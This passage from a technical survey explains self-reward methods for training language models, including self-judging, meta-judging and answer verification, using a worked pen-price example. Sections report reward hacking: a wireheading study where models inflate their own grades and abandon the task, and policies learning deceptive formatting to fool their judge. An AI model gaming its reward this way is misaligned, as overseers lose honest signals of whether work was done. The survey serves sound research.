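SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), also compares successive models. Its training pairs always label a human-written answer as better than the model's own, so it isn't a self-reward.

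### Two contrasting instructions

A prompt can create the second version without any training. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, introduced a method called DLMA, which uses a positive instruction p₊ and a negative one p₋. For harmlessness, the positive instruction tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the negative one tells it that it can generate any content regardless of ethics. The model writes answer a₁ under p₊ and answer a₂ under p₋, and the score compares them:

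R = log [π(a₁|p₊, q) / π(a₁|p₋, q)] − log [π(a₂|p₊, q) / π(a₂|p₋, q)]

Here q is the user's question. Suppose a₁ has log-probability −40 under the positive instruction and −46 under the negative one, while a₂ has −30 and −28. Then R = 6 − (−2) = 8, so a₁ ranks higher even though a₂ is more probable under both instructions.

By Bayes' rule, if both instructions are equally likely beforehand, each log-ratio is the log-odds that the answer came from the positive one. R is high when a₁ is more likely than a₂ to have come from the positive instruction. An answer could therefore score well by mentioning ethical guidelines, whether or not it is safer.

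Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain directly why the score works. They derive the score from the hypothesis that, for any attribute, there is a pair of positive and negative instructions such that the more a token improves the attribute, the more probable it is under the positive instruction than under the negative one. The hypothesis doesn't include a way to find such a pair.

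Training uses a version of DPO that requires a larger gap between the answers when R is larger, up to a limit. If R is negative, which suggests that a₁ is worse, training still pushes the model towards a₁, but less strongly.

GPT-4 judged the results for Llama2-7B, which the researchers had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark, the DLMA model beat the original in 55% of comparisons and lost 8%, with the rest tied. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, it won 58% and lost 19% on the harmlessness part, and won 46% and lost 15% on the helpfulness part. The 13B model's results were similar.

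Writing the answers under opposite instructions appears to matter more than scoring them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, full DLMA beat a version without the score by 30% to 17%, and it beat a version that wrote both answers under the same prompt by 53% to 24%. The paper also reports that DLMA surpasses reinforcement learning from human preference data, though the result of 40% to 38% is closer to a tie.

### Extra context for the scorer

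The second prompt can contain information instead of an instruction. In on-policy self-distillation, the policy writes an answer as usual, and a copy of the model then reads it with extra context, such as a worked solution. *VASPO* (2026) gives the standard loss as the average over the answer's tokens of

D(π(·|h_t, z) ‖ π(·|h_t))

where h_t is the prompt and the answer so far, z is the extra context and D is a divergence. The copy's predictions serve as a fixed target, and training moves the policy towards them.

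Suppose the policy is about to state the price of 18 pens and gives "72" a probability of 0.5 and "24" a probability of 0.4. A copy with the right solution in its prompt might give these tokens probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95. The log-ratio is −3.2 for "72" and +0.9 for "24", so the comparison identifies the wrong token, which a single score for the whole answer doesn't do. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) caps the contribution of each possible next token at 0.05 so that one large disagreement doesn't dominate the loss.

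This is a self-reward only if the context doesn't include outside answers or feedback, and it often does. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists worked solutions, demonstrations and test failures as possible contexts. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also mentions instructions to be concise, and solutions chosen by majority vote, which need no external supervision but carry over any errors in the vote.

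Context can also change the copy's predictions without adding any information about the problem. For example, a model with a full solution in its prompt may skip steps that the policy still needs. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) addresses this distinction. One test would be to show the copy a solution to a different problem and measure how much of the benefit remains.

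### A reward from one model's logits

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model, but it also derives a reward from trained weights, using the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. The justification comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour.

Let f(s, a) be the logit of token a after text s, and let V(s) = α · log Σ_a exp(f(s, a)/α), where α is a positive constant. A softmax with temperature α converts the logits to probabilities π(a|s), so α · log π(a|s) = f(s, a) − V(s).

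1. Next-token training maximizes the log-probability of the training text, so it maximizes the sum of f(s, a) − V(s) over that text.
2. One form of inverse reinforcement learning maximizes the same sum, with a Q-function in place of f. A Q-function gives the total reward to expect after choosing a token, including a bonus for later randomness. The trained logits are therefore also a solution for Q.
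3. That total consists of the token's own reward and the value of the text that results, s′. The token's reward is therefore r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′).
4. Substituting for f gives r(s, a) = α · log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). Over a whole answer, the values cancel except for the first, since V is zero after the end.

The reward of the whole answer is

r(x, y) = α · log π(y|x) + V(x)

V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so this reward ranks answers exactly as log-probability does. In the pen example, it ranks C first.

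*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the derivation mainly requires training data made up of nearly optimal demonstrations. Web text includes common mistakes, which the derivation also treats as expert behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument and concludes that the logits inherently are the Q-function. But the logits are only one of many solutions, because adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters V and the rewards of individual tokens.

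This ambiguity matters because, in their training run, Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by 0.95 to the power of its position instead of using the plain sum. The first 60 tokens therefore carried about 95% of the total weight. With this weighting, the values no longer cancel, and the final answer of a long solution hardly counts. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that confidence near the end of an answer best predicted its correctness.

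The paper also proves an upper bound on how far the model falls short of the expert. This bound grows linearly with the answer's length after reinforcement learning with this reward, and quadratically for the original model. Because both are upper limits, the result doesn't guarantee that training improves the model. The paper also predicts no benefit from a second round, since the trained policy is already optimal for the reward.

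Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with a frozen scorer raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.4% on MATH500 and from 19.0% to 20.4% on AIME 2024. The experiment had no control with a random or format reward. In the paper's sample answer, the original model starts writing Python code and invents the code's output, so some of the gain may come from cleaner answers.

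The reward was more accurate on chat and safety than on mathematics and code. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored the better of two responses higher in 70.2% of cases on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about the same as the best trained reward model in the comparison (70.1%). Its accuracy was 84.7% on chat and 91.2% on safety, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%.

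## Prompts that make the model grade its own answers

Most of the scores so far come from probabilities that a model computes while writing or reading an answer. A developer can also prompt the model to grade its own answer against a list of criteria. A model in this role is a self-judge. Its grades can cover qualities that voting doesn't measure, such as whether a story is well organised, so developers can use them on tasks with no single right answer.

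### From a grading prompt to a number

With the simplest prompt, the model explains its judgment and ends with a line such as "Score: 4", which a program then reads. Written scores are coarse, so many answers tie on a five-point scale, and two tied answers can't form a preference pair. The scores also vary from one sampled judgment to the next, so developers usually average several judgments of the same answer.

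Reading the score from the model's next-token probabilities avoids this sampling noise. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompt a model to rate an answer from 1 to 10 and compute

s(y|x) = Σ_i i · P(i | y, x)

P(i | y, x) is the probability of the score token i, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model rates pen sample A and gives the token "8" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.2. The score is then 6.7. If the model wrote a single score instead, it would write 8 half the time and 3 one time in five. The last step rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

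Researchers can also show the model two answers and ask which is better. The probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" then give the strength of the preference. The order of the answers affects these probabilities, especially with small models, so Lee and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 of being better than D when A comes first, but only 0.4 when A comes second, the average is 0.6.

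### Labels from a written principle

*Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model's comparisons to replace human labels for harmlessness, though people still labelled helpfulness. Given a conversation, a written principle and two responses, the model chose between "(A)" and "(B)". The normalized probabilities of the two options became training targets for a preference model, which supplied the reward. This was not yet a self-reward, because the model that gave the feedback was independent of the policy and its feedback reached the policy through a separately trained preference model.

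Lee and colleagues used a judge more similar to the policy. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was either the largest version or another copy of the smallest. In some runs they trained a reward model on the judge's preferences, and in others they used the judge's 1–10 scores directly as the reward. The table shows how often human raters preferred the policy's outputs after reinforcement learning to its outputs before.

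| Source of the reward | Summaries (%) | Helpful dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human labels | 73 | 64 |
| Reward model trained on the large judge's labels | 71 | 63 |
| Reward model trained on the small judge's labels | 68 | – |
| Small judge's scores, used directly | 74 | 66 |

In the dialogue run with direct scores, the judge and the initial policy were the same model, so the 66% result counts as self-improvement. The judge stayed frozen while the policy changed.

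On summaries, the small judge agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large judge, yet the difference between the policies trained on their labels (68% and 71%) was not statistically significant. A judge's scattered errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not. The policies trained on the large judge's labels wrote longer summaries, although they still beat the initial policy after a correction for length.

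Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, also used the frozen initial model as the judge. They prompted it to score translations and summaries from 1 to 10 and to give a yes-or-no verdict on answers to reasoning problems. With models of 80 to 780 million parameters, they report a 5.6% increase in accuracy on reasoning tasks. On translation, BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

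The method assumes that evaluating a text is easier than writing it. To check this, Pang and colleagues had models from the FLAN-T5 family write sentences containing a given set of words, then judge whether each sentence met the requirement. The models judged correctly more often than they wrote correctly, by about 15% for the smaller models. This comparison favors judging, because a model that gets 60% of its sentences wrong could reject all of them and score 60% as a judge, against 40% as a writer. On summaries and translations, the model's choices between two of its own answers correlated with standard metrics at only 0.16 to 0.29. Correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained, although Pang and colleagues call self-evaluation reliable on this evidence.

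### Self-Rewarding Language Models

A judge model with frozen weights can't improve during training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) therefore used one model to both write answers and grade them, so that each round of training updates both abilities. They tested this on Llama 2 70B.

Training began with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked several human-written responses to each prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,200 of the best responses and on 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model write justifications and scores, then kept those whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking. They discarded some examples with a score of 4 because that score was too common.

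The grading prompt awards up to five points, one each if the response

- is relevant to the question
- covers a substantial part of it
- answers its basic elements in a useful way
- is clear, well organised and written from the perspective of an AI assistant
- shows expert knowledge and fits the question perfectly.

None of the points explicitly depends on whether the answer is correct. The wording of the prompt also matters. Before any training on grading, the model ranked pairs of responses as people did 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point prompt that described levels of quality instead of adding up points. The 26.6% is worse than guessing, probably because tied scores count as errors.

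A round of self-rewarding then has five steps.

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts that resemble the human ones.
2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

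The paper counts three iterations, but the first is fine-tuning on human data. Only the second and third use DPO on self-graded answers, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to determine when to stop each round, so the procedure still relied partly on an outside model.

The pen samples show how the choice of pairs can go wrong. Suppose the self-judge gives these grades.

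| Sample | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 24 | 24 | 72 | 72 | 24 | 54 |
| Grade | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

D gets a 5 for its fluent working, although 72 is wrong, and F gets a 1. The preference pair is D over F, so DPO teaches the model the wrong answer 72, and the three correct samples don't enter training. The judge still ranks the correct sample higher in six of the nine possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect sample. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-graded samples makes the outcome depend on D, the one answer it overrated. GRPO would use all six grades, giving D an advantage of +1.21, each correct sample +0.49 and C −0.97. The advantages add up to +1.46 for the samples that answer 24 and only +0.24 for those that answer 72.

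### Did the answers and the judge improve?

The table shows the model's results from the end of fine-tuning through two rounds of DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are not corrected for length. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge.

| Measure | Fine-tuned | One DPO round | Two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
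| MT-Bench score | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions accuracy (%) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model after one round of DPO beat the fine-tuned model 55.5% to 11.7%, with the rest tied. The second round's model then beat the first round's 47.7% to 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order.

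Part of the improvement may come from length, since answers became more than twice as long and judges tend to favour long ones. Accuracy on GSM8K and Natural Questions, which have known answers, fell in both rounds, although Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such benchmarks as roughly unchanged. They suggest that the Open Assistant prompts contain too little reasoning. The grading prompt may also contribute, because it has no separate point for a correct result.

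The judge improved mostly before it graded anything for training. The grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarding rounds added only three more percentage points. That small gain is still interesting because the DPO pairs contained no judgments. Yuan and colleagues think a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. However, the test used human-written responses, so it doesn't show that the model became better at grading its own answers. The share of its perfect scores that went to the best response fell slightly in the last round, from 44.3% to 43.2%.

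A later theory paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), uses the same name for a different signal. It defines its "LLM-as-a-Judge Self-Reward" as log π(y|x), the log-probability of the answer. On the pen question, C ranks first by that score but second to last by the invented grades. We can therefore infer little about training with one signal from an analysis of the other.

### Judging the judgments

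*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the model to judge as well as to answer, because its answers may stop improving if its judging is not trained. The same model also acts as a meta-judge, reading two judgments of one answer and deciding which applies the criteria more accurately.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times with the same five-point prompt as before. The answers with high and low average grades form the usual preference pairs. To train the judge, the method picks the answer whose grades vary most. The meta-judge then compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and a win counts for less in the position that wins more often. The method gives each judgment an Elo score, chosen so that the difference between two scores best predicts which judgment wins. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores form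 another preference pair for DPO.

The method also limits answer length. The winner is the shortest answer graded close to the top, and the loser is the longest graded close to the bottom. In the pen example, if "close" means within one point, A, B, D and E are candidates to win. D is the shortest, so the pair is still D over F. The rule stops answers from growing but can't distinguish a concise solution from a wrong one.

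The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, corrected for length. Both methods used the length rule, so they differ only in the judge's training.

| Stage | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on grading | 25.47 | 25.47 |
| Round 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 |
| Round 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 |
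| Round 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 |
| Round 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 |

Self-rewarding without a meta-judge accounts for 10 of the 14 points gained. Answer length stayed at about 2,000 throughout, so this supports Yuan and colleagues' result better than their own figures do. The meta-judge's contribution is less certain. The model trained with it led by only 0.6 points after round 3 and by 4 points after round 4, although the judge had received no training pairs since round 2. The paper also reports that the model's judging improved.

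A meta-judge can only correct mistakes that the model detects when reading them. It also favours length, as the judge does, so the method had to filter out overly long judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes biases shared by the judge and meta-judge as an open problem. A model that misreads the price of the pens while answering may misread it again while grading and while checking the grade.

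*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the judge grade individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of adding another judge. A judge of whole answers could give D a high score for its fluency, but to do the same when grading step by step, it would have to accept the line that sets the price of one pen at 4 dollars.

### Comparisons and consistent verdicts

Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning, which Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SERL*, uses no human grading examples. Its judge compares answers instead of scoring them, since Ou and colleagues consider relative judgments easier and more reliable. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, which make six pairs, and the judge compares each pair four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. An answer's basic reward is the number of comparisons it wins divided by the total:

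r(y) = wins(y) / 24

Each answer takes part in 12 comparisons, so the maximum is 0.5. To control length, the method counts a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and gives more credit to a shorter winner. No two of the six pen samples are that close in length, so this rule would discard every comparison among them.

The judge receives a separate reward for each verdict, +1 if the answer it picked also ranks higher overall and −1 if that answer ranks lower. GRPO trains the model on its answers and verdicts together, without a KL penalty.

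Rewarding consistent verdicts is much like majority voting, with verdicts in place of answers. If D wins most of its comparisons, a verdict that correctly prefers A to D gets a reward of −1, and training makes such verdicts rarer. A judge that always preferred the answer with more headings would get nearly the maximum reward. But a judge that always picked the first answer would get no reward, because swapping the order would split every pair evenly and leave all the answers tied.

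Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and compared several methods on AlpacaEval 2. RLSC rewards the raw probability of the answer.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.37 |
| RLSC | 52.11 |
| Self-Rewarding, without human seed data | 51.29 |
| Meta-Rewarding, without human seed data | 54.73 |
| SERL | 59.90 |
| SERL without the judge's reward | 54.50 |
| SERL without order swapping | 54.01 |

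SERL gained 7.5 points, but only about two when the judge received no training. Without order swapping, the judge became biased toward whichever answer came second. Self-Rewarding scored slightly below the untrained model after Ou and colleagues removed its human seed data to make the comparison fair. This result suggests that the grading examples in that data were important to Yuan and colleagues' success, although the base model was also different.

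GPT-4o preferred the trained model's output to the original model's, with win rates of 62.8% on summaries and 61.5% on stories. These tests don't establish that the model's own judge became more accurate, because they measure the judge only through the answers of the model it helped train. Language model judges also tend to share preferences, so a policy trained to score well with its own judge may score well with GPT-4o for reasons that people would not endorse.

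### Rubrics and critics with an outside anchor

Developers of large models have also adopted self-judges. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K2, in 2025. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes how Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The criteria depend on the task, and Yang and colleagues mention explicit ones for success and tool use.

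Moonshot AI also keeps updating this critic on tasks whose answers a program can check. These tasks show whether the critic's verdicts are right, which rewards for consistency can't do. The critic then grades essays and conversations, which no program can check. The reward therefore depends partly on ground truth, and the scheme relies on judgment learned from checkable tasks carrying over to the rest. It may not carry over, since a critic that has learned to catch a wrong price for 18 pens has not necessarily learned what makes an essay persuasive.

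Agnihotri and Kapoor list two later systems with related designs. DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as a reward model that follows rubrics. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks the answers in a tournament of comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company has built a competing judge, say that none of these developers reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

### What a self-judge has to get right

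Self-grading can improve a policy only if the model can distinguish good answers from bad ones when prompted, judges its own answers by the same standard as others, and keeps doing both as training changes it.

Judging an answer is easiest when checking it takes less skill than writing it. Checking whether a sentence contains four given words is easy, but checking an answer for the price of 18 pens takes nearly the same understanding of the question as working out the price.

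Judges also respond to features other than quality, and Silva and colleagues list length, position, concreteness and similarity to the judge's own output. These biases don't all matter equally for a self-reward. When every candidate comes from the same policy, a judge that adds one point to all its own answers changes neither the ranking nor the GRPO advantages. Leniency distorts the reward when it varies between answers, for example if the judge is most generous to answers in the model's most typical style.

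*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that bias, overconfidence or a change in the kind of answers being graded can distort the results of training with an AI judge. As training proceeds, a frozen judge has to grade answers increasingly unlike those of the initial model, while a judge that is also being trained can lose its ability to grade well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends safeguards such as filtering out poor critiques, using different models as critics and adding external checks where they exist. The last two make the reward more trustworthy by relying less on the model's own judgment.

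### When training rewards the grade itself

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a design especially vulnerable to wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The model writes an answer y and then a grade g between 0 and 1, and training can change both. The model could therefore wirehead by writing a high grade whatever its answer.

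Suppose an honest grade averages at most r, where r is below 1 because the model's answers are imperfect. Writing g = 1 earns a reward of 1 whatever the answer is, which is at least 1 − r more than honest grading earns on average. The model therefore has an incentive to write g = 1. Africa and Ting prove that this advantage remains when the model also values future rewards, because the same future rewards are available after either choice. This argument holds even if the answers don't get worse. But once every grade is 1, a better answer earns nothing extra, so the reward no longer gives the model a reason to do the task.

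They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from letting the grade set the reward. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. For summaries, the true score was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds on 100 examples and used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones.

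On summarization, Llama's self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, and the model mostly abandoned the task. In the control condition, the reward and the true score were both about 0.20.

The other results were less extreme. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, reached about 0.92 on summarization but only about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work on them has a lower expected reward.

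Summarization also exaggerates the size of the effect. Inflation on this task was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating the grade earned no reward. Some of that is overconfidence, but some must come from the scale, since a good summary can share few words with the reference, and a model that grades such a summary 0.8 isn't necessarily wrong about its quality. Letting the grade set the reward added roughly 0.37 to the inflation. The true score under selfgrade, which was a quarter of the control's, is more informative.

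The experiment's result doesn't apply directly to the other methods, because its reward made high grades themselves more probable. Lee and colleagues and Pang and colleagues used frozen judges, which the policy couldn't change. Yuan and colleagues updated the judge, but they used DPO to train it only on answers, not on the grades it had given. Meta-Rewarding and SERL do train judgments, but they reward them for winning a comparison or for consistency, not for giving high grades.

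Under all of these designs, a policy can still raise its grades indirectly by writing whatever the judge overrates. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers more than doubled in length. Without its length rule, SERL produced summaries of more than 1,000 tokens within a few dozen steps, compared with about 600 with the rule. Length is easy to control because it is easy to measure, but a confident tone or a false claim to have checked the arithmetic would be much harder to filter out.

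## Prompts that make the model check whether its answer is correct

A model given a grading prompt can give a high mark to fluent but wrong working, as it did with sample D. A narrower prompt shows the model a question and an answer and asks only whether the answer is correct. The reward is either the verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no, or the probability the model assigns to "yes". Stories and other open-ended answers still need quality grades, but questions with one correct answer, such as the price of 18 pens, don't.

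Training on such a check assumes that checking an answer is easier for the model than solving the problem. It also assumes that the verdict depends on whether the answer is right, not just on how plausible it looks.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced the probability version, which they called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled an answer from a model, showed the model the question and its answer, and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true. They used P(True) to evaluate answers, not to train the model.

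The tasks were trivia, story completion, arithmetic, GSM8K and short Python programs, and the models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. P(True) separated correct from incorrect answers, and did so better in larger models. The largest model's sampled answers were correct more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall.

Models found it harder to check their own samples than to judge other true-or-false statements, because they tend to find their own samples more plausible. Presumably, if a model is likely to write an answer, it also finds that answer likely when it reads it. The models couldn't tell who had written an answer, so they weren't favouring answers they recognised as their own.

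P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included examples of such judgments, which require answers already known to be correct or incorrect. Adding more examples mostly improved calibration and did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the model several of its other samples before the one to be checked also helped. Kadavath and colleagues compare this to majority voting, since a prompt in which three of six samples give the answer 24 contains some of the same information as a vote.

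In training, using the verdict as the reward gives different advantages than using the probability. Suppose the model gives the pen samples these values of P(True), and a value above 0.5 counts as a yes.

| Sample | Final answer | P(True) | Advantage from the verdict | Advantage from P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0.90 | +0.71 | +0.97 |
| B | 24 | 0.80 | +0.71 | +0.64 |
| C | 72 | 0.30 | −1.41 | −1.03 |
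| D | 72 | 0.85 | +0.71 | +0.80 |
| E | 24 | 0.70 | +0.71 | +0.30 |
| F | 54 | 0.10 | −1.41 | −1.69 |

D gets the same verdict as the three correct samples and a higher probability than two of them. The probability contains more information, but when the model is wrong about an answer, the extra information can be wrong too.

If a judge is strong enough, its probability that an answer is correct can replace the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor used this probability as the reward when training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when they trained on the known answers. A random reward added less than a percentage point. The judge was a separate model with 26 billion parameters, which they had calibrated on 1,024 labelled answers, so this isn't a self-reward. Even this judge was overconfident when they trained only on problems that Qwen3-1.7B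 mostly failed. It gave those answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct.

### Training on the verdict

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no verdicts as the reward for GRPO. They call this method RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward). A frozen copy of the initial model gives the verdicts. It receives only the question and the text inside the policy's answer tags, so commentary outside the tags can't influence the verdict. On the pen question, this judge would receive D's "72" but not the fluent working that led to it.

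Simonds and colleagues' first task was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (5 × 7 + 3) / 2. Finding a solution takes some searching, but checking one takes only a short calculation and a count of the numbers, which is easy to forget. Simonds and colleagues give (7 × 3) − 2, which also equals 19, as an example of a valid solution, but it leaves out the 5. This breaks a rule in a prompt later adapted from theirs, which requires every number to appear exactly once.

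One experiment tested four judging prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, from simple to very explicit. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong expressions with every prompt. The policy then learned to use deceptive formatting and misleading calculations to get the judge to accept wrong expressions under all but the most explicit prompt, and the self-reward diverged from the true reward. With the most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20% over the baseline, roughly as much as when a program checked the expressions.

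That result relied on more outside information than the reward itself uses. Simonds and colleagues revised the prompt several times to reduce false approvals, and they used the checking program to find which prompts the policy had exploited. A developer without such a program would have seen only that the self-reward was rising.

He and colleagues ran their own Countdown experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, using 4,000 training puzzles and 1,000 validation puzzles. The model wrote an expression and then judged it, and its verdict was the reward. For comparison, they also trained the models with rewards based on trajectory-level entropy (the average log-probability per token) and on the ground truth. Both models reached higher validation accuracy with their own verdicts than with the entropy reward.

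Around step 200, the verdicts agreed less often with the true result, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the checker. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Agreement above 0.5 is only weak evidence that the checker works, because a checker that approved every answer would agree with the true result as often as the policy was right. Agreement can therefore recover because the policy solves more puzzles, without the checker improving. The rising true reward is stronger evidence. Approving every answer would give each one an advantage of zero, so the policy must have been learning from verdicts that contained some information.

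The wording of the prompt again affected whether the model learned. One prompt, adapted from Simonds and colleagues, listed four conditions to verify. The other also told the model not to look for a new expression and to reject empty or malformed ones immediately. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the second prompt, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, improving from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%. Following the checking instructions is evidently a separate skill, and a small base model may lack it even when the arithmetic is easy.

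In the Countdown experiment, the model produced the verdict in response to a prompt, so the reward is still a self-reward, even though the puzzle makes checking easy. He et al. class it as external and compare it to a compiler or a proof assistant, which stays equally reliable however sophisticated the policy becomes. But those programs follow fixed rules, while the model's verdicts became less accurate when the policy began to exploit them, and a change of wording could make them useless. The results still suggest that, on a task where checking is easy, the verdict is a better reward than the model's confidence in its answer.

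Finding an integral is another such task, since differentiating a proposed answer shows whether it is correct. On a set of simple integrals, the Qwen2.5-7B judge in Simonds and colleagues' experiments approved about 10% of incorrect answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The policy still improved. At those error rates, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1, so the reward still favors correct answers by a wide margin. However, false approvals slowly became more frequent during training.

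They then had the same model write about 9,000 practice integrals, solve them and judge the solutions. On the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, the trained model scored 43%, an improvement of 8% over the original. They point out that this beats GPT-4o's 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point difference means little. The model eventually stopped improving, and they think this was probably because the frozen judge had reached its limits.

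A judge can be useful even if it is worse at solving the problems than the model it judges. With GPT-4o as judge, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that already scored 50% on the exam reached 67%. GPT-4o was also harder to fool and less sensitive to the prompt than Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o is a separate model, so this isn't self-improvement, but the result supports the idea that checking an integral takes less ability than finding one.

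### A verdict from one token

Writing out a verdict costs extra computation for every answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, instead read the model's assessment from its next-token probabilities immediately after the end of the answer. They pick a special token that the model never otherwise uses and let it stand for "this solution is correct". The score is

r_s = β_v · [log π(z_c | x, y) − c_ref]

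Here z_c is the special token, β_v is a scaling constant, and c_ref is the token's average log-probability under the original model, about −23 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The formula comes from treating the verdict as a one-token answer with a reward of 1 for being right. The KL-regularized optimum then gives

reward = β_v · log(π(z_c | x, y) / π_ref(z_c | x, y)) + β_v · log Z

In DPO, log Z cancels only between two answers to the same prompt, but here it is nearly zero. For a correct solution, Z is 1 + π_ref(z_c) · (exp(1/β_v) − 1), which differs from 1 by about two millionths when β_v = 0.1 and the reference probability is e⁻²³. An ordinary word wouldn't work as well as z_c. If "Yes" had a reference probability of e⁻⁹, Z would be about 3.7, and ignoring log Z would shift the score by 0.13.

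A score of 1 corresponds to a log-probability of −13, so even after a solution that the model rates as correct, the token has a probability of about two in a million and almost never appears in the text. The cutoff between yes and no is a score of 0.5, or a log-probability of −18. If the token's log-probability were −14 after pen sample A and −17 after pen sample D, their scores would be 0.9 and 0.6, and the model would accept both.

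Before training, the score r_s does not indicate whether a solution is correct. LaSeR adds a squared error to the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which pulls r_s towards 1 for solutions that match the known answer and towards 0 for the others. After a warm-up period, r_s also contributes 10% of the advantage in training, and the known answers supply the rest. Training therefore requires labels, but the finished model can score new answers without them.

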